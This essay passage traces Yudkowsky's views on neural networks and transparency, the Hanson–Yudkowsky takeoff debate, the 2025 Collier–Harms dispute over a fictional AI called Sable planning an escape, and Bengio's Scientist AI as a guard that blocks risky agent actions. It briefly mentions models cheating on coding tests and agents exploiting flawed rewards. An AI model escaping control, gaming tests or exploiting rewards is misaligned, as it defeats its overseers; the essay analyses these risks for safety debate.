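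Yudkowsky and Norvig plainly shared a vocabulary, which is some support for the view that Yudkowsky's picture was an ordinary one. But Norvig's team departed from the theory as soon as doing so gave better translations. In 2016 Google replaced that system with a neural network, which moved much further from the theory.

### What might work and what to trust

A few weeks after that essay, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, listed five ways in which people hoped to get AI without understanding intelligence:

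1. Buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for the Internet to become complex enough for intelligence to emerge.
3. Type in a huge number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan a brain and copy it part by part.
5. Evolve an AI, as natural selection evolved people.

He conceded that such hopes are "not necessarily false". He thought that copying a brain would eventually work, and that evolution would too, although it might take a computer the size of the Moon. He made no such concession about the first method, which is the closest of the five to what the leading developers later did. The omission is only weak evidence that he doubted this method, but it fits with everything else he wrote about neural networks at the time.

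He objected to all five partly because he thought they were unlikely to succeed soon. He argued that someone who wants to fly needs the idea of lift, and that knowing only that birds can fly isn't enough. His other objection was about safety, and it applies even if a method succeeds. He held that a person who builds a mind without knowing how it works has no grounds for expecting a good result. "For all you knew, the AI would go out and slaughter orphans," he told an acquaintance who admired neural networks because nobody understood them.

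In a comment on the post, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected that some systems are just a mass of details and that AI's record of great insights was not encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether a compact theory exists is a separate question from how soon anyone will find it. In the same thread he called Russell and Norvig's textbook "gorgeous" and praised statistical learning because its researchers could often state what regularity in the data a method relies on. He presented mainstream AI as being on his side, since he thought that the field as a whole had moved on from mysterious methods and that the people still attached to them were mostly those trying to build AGI.

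When LessWrong reran the essay in December 2012, two months after the ImageNet result, one reader objected in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that machine learning "routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand" and that these outperform other methods. This claim about what works has held up much better than the essay.

The recommendation appeared before the essay, in Yudkowsky (2006), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted two years before it was published. He opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. He later writes that neural networks and evolved programs had grown more powerful over decades, but calls both unsuitable for Friendly AI. Users can't see how a neural network reaches its decisions. An evolved program does what its makers asked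 under the conditions they tested, but may also do something else. An AI that repeatedly rewrites itself must keep exactly the same goal each time, and he saw no way to ensure this with either method.

He then described a "nightmare scenario" in which the world has a stock of mature, powerful and public AI techniques that combine to yield an unfriendly AI, but would have to redo three decades of work to build a friendly one. His concern suggests that he thought opaque methods could become powerful.

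### Opening the machine

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue for transparency using the example of a hypothetical bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The program isn't given the applicants' race, but approvals of black applicants fall anyway. In a test with ten apparently equally qualified people, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that if the program is a complicated neural network or was produced by an evolutionary algorithm, nobody may ever find out why. If it uses decision trees or a Bayesian network, an auditor may discover that it relies on the addresses of people who were born or used to live in poor districts.

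Suppose the network has a table for the chance of default, with one row for each combination of income and former address. The auditor finds that at the same income the table gives 4% for most districts and 12% for a few, and that the bank rejects anyone above 8%. Those few districts are mostly black. The auditor can identify the harmful assumption from the table's labelled rows without understanding the whole program.

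Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted a different kind of inspection for AGI. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, or they would have been as good at chess as it was, but they had good reason to expect that the moves would lead to a win. Similarly, the makers of an AGI could not foresee its actions across thousands of situations that nobody had imagined, so they would have to verify what it was *trying* to do. A table of default rates, however easy to read, doesn't show the machine's goal. A separate utility function would be most useful when an inspector needed to find that goal.

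Many people who worked on safety-critical systems agreed with the general point, and MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), by Muehlhauser, collects their statements. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, wrote in 1977 that programs should be "intelligible and explicit" if people were to stay in control of them. Blay Whitby argued in 1996 that the safety problems of older AI were "as nothing" next to those of neural networks and evolved programs, which people can test on many cases without learning exactly how they work. In 2009 Sebastian Nusser reported that experts in safety-related fields were suspicious of even very accurate neural networks because nobody could prove they would perform well on every possible input.

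Muehlhauser was looking for agreement and claimed only to describe one common view. He also acknowledged that the most powerful methods tended to be the hardest to interpret. Machine-learning researchers mostly chose accuracy over interpretability. Bostrom and Yudkowsky complained that even resistance to deliberate manipulation, a basic requirement in computer security, rarely came up in machine-learning journals.

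The engineers had reason to be suspicious. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a neural network to steer a vehicle by having it observe his own driving. It did well until it reached a bridge, where the vehicle swerved. After many tests he worked out that the network had been steering by the grass at the roadside, which the bridge lacked. Twenty-five years later, according to Scientific American, deciphering such systems had become "exponentially harder and more urgent".

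Muehlhauser listed several limits of readable methods. A Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. A logical program with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he did not know whether this would still be true with 100,000 of each, since a user can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a given statement. Engineers can prove mathematically that some software meets its specification, but in one well-known IBM project they applied formal methods to only about a tenth of the system. Such a proof also protects only against the dangers that the person who wrote the specification thought of.

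Pathfinder was readable because Nathwani had supplied all its variables. A Bayesian AGI that had learned its own variables from most of what people have written would not be readable. The transparency that the safety writers admired in these networks came at least as much from their small scale and human authors as from Bayes's rule.

### A machine that rewrites itself

The textbooks supplied beliefs, utilities and a preference for methods that somebody understands, but they contained much less about machines that redesign themselves. An agent in Russell and Norvig's book may revise its probabilities or its estimates of reward, but the program that revises them stays as the designer left it. Yampolskiy (2015), who surveyed self-improving software, called it "a dream of computer scientists since the inception of the field". The safety writers took the idea of an intelligence explosion from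 Good and made it central. Whether one happens depends on how much further improvement each gain makes possible. If every improvement leads to another half as large, the total is only twice the first step, and at nine tenths it is ten times the first step. If each leads to one at least as large, growth continues until something else stops it. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where a small change in the number of neutrons each fission releases can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away.

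Hanson disputed this in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He asked readers to imagine a company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world, and said that Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones from a brilliant team. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a project's output becomes its own input. He argued that Engelbart's software made his staff somewhat more productive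 but left their brains as they were, while an AI would be improving the intelligence that makes the improvements.

An economist writing for Econlib (2016) judged that Hanson had won the debate, and added that he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived within ten years. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in American cities well within that time, so he was too pessimistic about the pace of AI, although this does not settle the debate.

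A neural network that writes better training programs than people do could start the same process, so the argument doesn't require the machine to be Bayesian, or even well understood. The Bayesian design matters because it affects whether a successor keeps the same goal. An AI that can read its own utility function can copy it exactly into its successor, as Omohundro expected. An AI whose aims are spread across billions of parameters would have to train a successor without being sure it would share those aims, a problem its human makers already face.

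### The dispute of September 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers "grow" modern AI systems instead of crafting them, so nobody can put the right values in by hand. Collier objects that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI. She says the danger he saw then was that an AI's values would shift suddenly as it improved itself. If that is right, how people built the earlier, dumber system hardly matters. She therefore thinks Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about current systems when these help their case and retreat to "the realm of pure reason" when they do not. For example, today's most capable systems learn from human writing, and so take in human values and ways of thinking, which does not help their case. When chatbots have harmed people, she says, the motives have not been very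 alien, such as flattering users to keep them coming back and make money for the developer.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered Collier within days. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms (2025) agrees that the essential argument does not depend on any architecture, and does not find this embarrassing. He says the book discusses present systems because readers know them and because they show how little their makers understand. He also rejects Collier's history. He does not remember Yudkowsky ever being optimistic about writing in the right values by hand, or worrying only that values would shift during self-improvement. He says the old argument was that nobody knew how to write down the right values or specify a process that would arrive at them.

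He admits that the problem now looks different, and repeats a point Yudkowsky had made a few days earlier. The old fear was an AI with almost the right values, one that cares about love, happiness and honour but not about music or freedom. Current methods are too crude to get that close. The trouble now is that training may get some of the values roughly right for the situations it covers, while the outcomes the system would most prefer elsewhere are nothing like what its makers hoped for.

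Yudkowsky's writing before 2010 contains evidence for both readings. Collier can point to the 2006 chapter, in which a safe AI carries an exact goal through many rounds of self-improvement, and to Yudkowsky's view that understanding had to come before success. Harms can point to the same chapter's nightmare scenario and to the remark about orphans. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and other MIRI researchers also extended the argument from designed machines to AIs that evolution produces. Collier's description of the AI Yudkowsky had in mind as "hand-coded" is too simple as well, because the 2008 essay praises Bayesian networks partly for their ability to learn from data.

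Harms is therefore right about the warning, which from early on covered systems that nobody understands. Collier is right about the remedy, and probably about what Yudkowsky expected to work. Harms's reply does not resolve her deeper complaint, because a conclusion that follows whether people craft AI or grow it may be robust or may be closed to evidence. The way to tell is to ask what observation would weaken it. The influence of human text on AI is a plausible example. Someone who expected a mind picked almost at random from all possible minds should be at least a little reassured that the first capable ones write so much like people, although this does not prove that they care about things as people do.

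The discussion under Harms's post moved away from architecture. Collier conceded that her term for the rapid takeoff the book needs was too extreme. She still held that the book requires some radical break between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors, because it claims that present safety methods *will* fail, not just that they might. In the book's story, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight and comes up with a plan to escape. Collier asked why studying models that already cheat on coding tests would teach nobody how to contain Sable, if Sable is only a stronger version of them. A reader replied that Sable's earlier versions could have had the same thoughts but lacked the ability to act on them.

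Harms compared the situation to an asteroid on course for the Earth. Engineers may know a great deal about spacecraft and still have only one chance to deflect it, because a failure would be final. Collier answered that the level of intelligence needed to take over the world depends on how people and other AIs respond, and on slow work such as biological experiments. They disagree about whether practice on weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, a question that the work of Bayes and Pearl cannot help answer.

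### Yudkowsky and neural networks

In his old remarks, Yudkowsky criticized neural networks themselves as well as their marketing. He wrote that a network trained by backpropagation resembles biology about as much as "a voodoo doll resembles its victim". In a 2008 comment, he called himself "no fan of neurons".

It is hard to imagine someone who thought this research was promising writing these passages. His defenders read them as an attack on the bad argument that a program will be intelligent because it looks a little like a brain. Most of the passages do literally attack that argument, and a wide but otherwise crude network of 2008 would indeed not have become an AGI, but this doesn't show that he thought the research was promising. Some have suggested that he saw the promise and kept quiet to avoid encouraging dangerous work, but someone trying to keep quiet would probably not have made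 fun of the idea repeatedly.

Yudkowsky's low opinion of neural networks was common in 2008. Their best results were on handwritten digits and similar tasks, and few researchers expected more. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, was an exception and expected AI to reach human level in about the mid-2020s. Reviewers who preferred support vector machines mostly wanted better results and cleaner theory. Yudkowsky also wanted to know what a machine would do once it was much smarter than its makers, and this less common concern mattered most to him.

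He changed his forecast in stages. In 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had overtaken earlier Go programs within days of beginning self-play, he presented this as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. He continued to doubt that adding layers to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, would be enough to reach AGI. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected the method to go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. In a TED talk that year he guessed that AI would become smarter than humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers".

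In the same talk he described these systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers that developers nudge until they start to work. His opinion of how well people understand neural networks had barely changed in fifteen years, while his opinion of what the networks can do had reversed, as one would expect if his recommendation had never depended on his prediction. He therefore can't claim much credit for foresight about the technology, only for having disliked it early for a reason that still applies.

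### A Bayesian predictor without goals

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has unexpectedly revived the wish for an AI that holds explicit probabilities. In February 2025 he and a dozen colleagues published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that the industry should stop racing to build agents and propose an alternative they call Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals.

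The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, each with a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

This is the ideal Bayesian reasoner again, but neural networks would learn to approximate the sum, since nobody expects to compute it exactly. Bengio's group had already tried this on a small scale with Bayesian networks, which Pearl invented. In 2022 Tristan Deleu, Bengio and others trained a neural network to build them one arrow at a time, so that it produces each finished diagram with a frequency about equal to its posterior probability. If the data make one diagram three times as probable as another, it should turn up three times as often. A program that searches for the single best diagram does not show this uncertainty.

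A language model learns to continue a text as a person would, so it can pick up any aims and deceptions behind the text. Bengio and his colleagues want Scientist AI to treat the fact that somebody wrote a sentence as evidence, and to look for theories that explain why they wrote it. One possible explanation is that the sentence is true.

One proposed use of the predictor is as a guard on other AIs. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the predictor assigns a probability of 99% to a theory under which the risk is 0.1%, and 1% to a theory under which it is 40%. The average risk is about 0.5%, so the action goes ahead. In 2024, Bengio and others considered a more cautious rule, under which the guard uses the plausible theory that predicts the highest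 risk. If a theory with a probability of 1% counts as plausible, the guard uses the 40% figure and blocks the action. However, a guard that counts every remote theory as plausible will block almost everything.

In influence diagram terms, this machine has chance nodes but no decision or utility nodes. Most of the early safety writers' argument does not apply to it, because a pure predictor has no goal to pursue, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which is built to win games. Bengio's group also expects the design to become safer with more computing power, since its answers should move closer to the correct Bayesian ones. By contrast, more computing power makes an agent with a flawed reward better at exploiting the flaw.

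The separation that makes this possible is also easy to undo. Anyone who can ask the predictor what would happen after each of a hundred actions can turn it into an agent by adding a utility function, picking the best answer and repeating. Customers who want whole projects done have a reason to do this. The guard needs a definition of harm, which somebody has to write. The networks that approximate the sum would be as hard to read as any others. Their theories might be legible, if training can make them so, but inspectors would have to examine the system's internals to establish whether it relies on the theories it reports. In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to try to build such a system, with about $30 million in donations, far less than the leading companies spend on agents.
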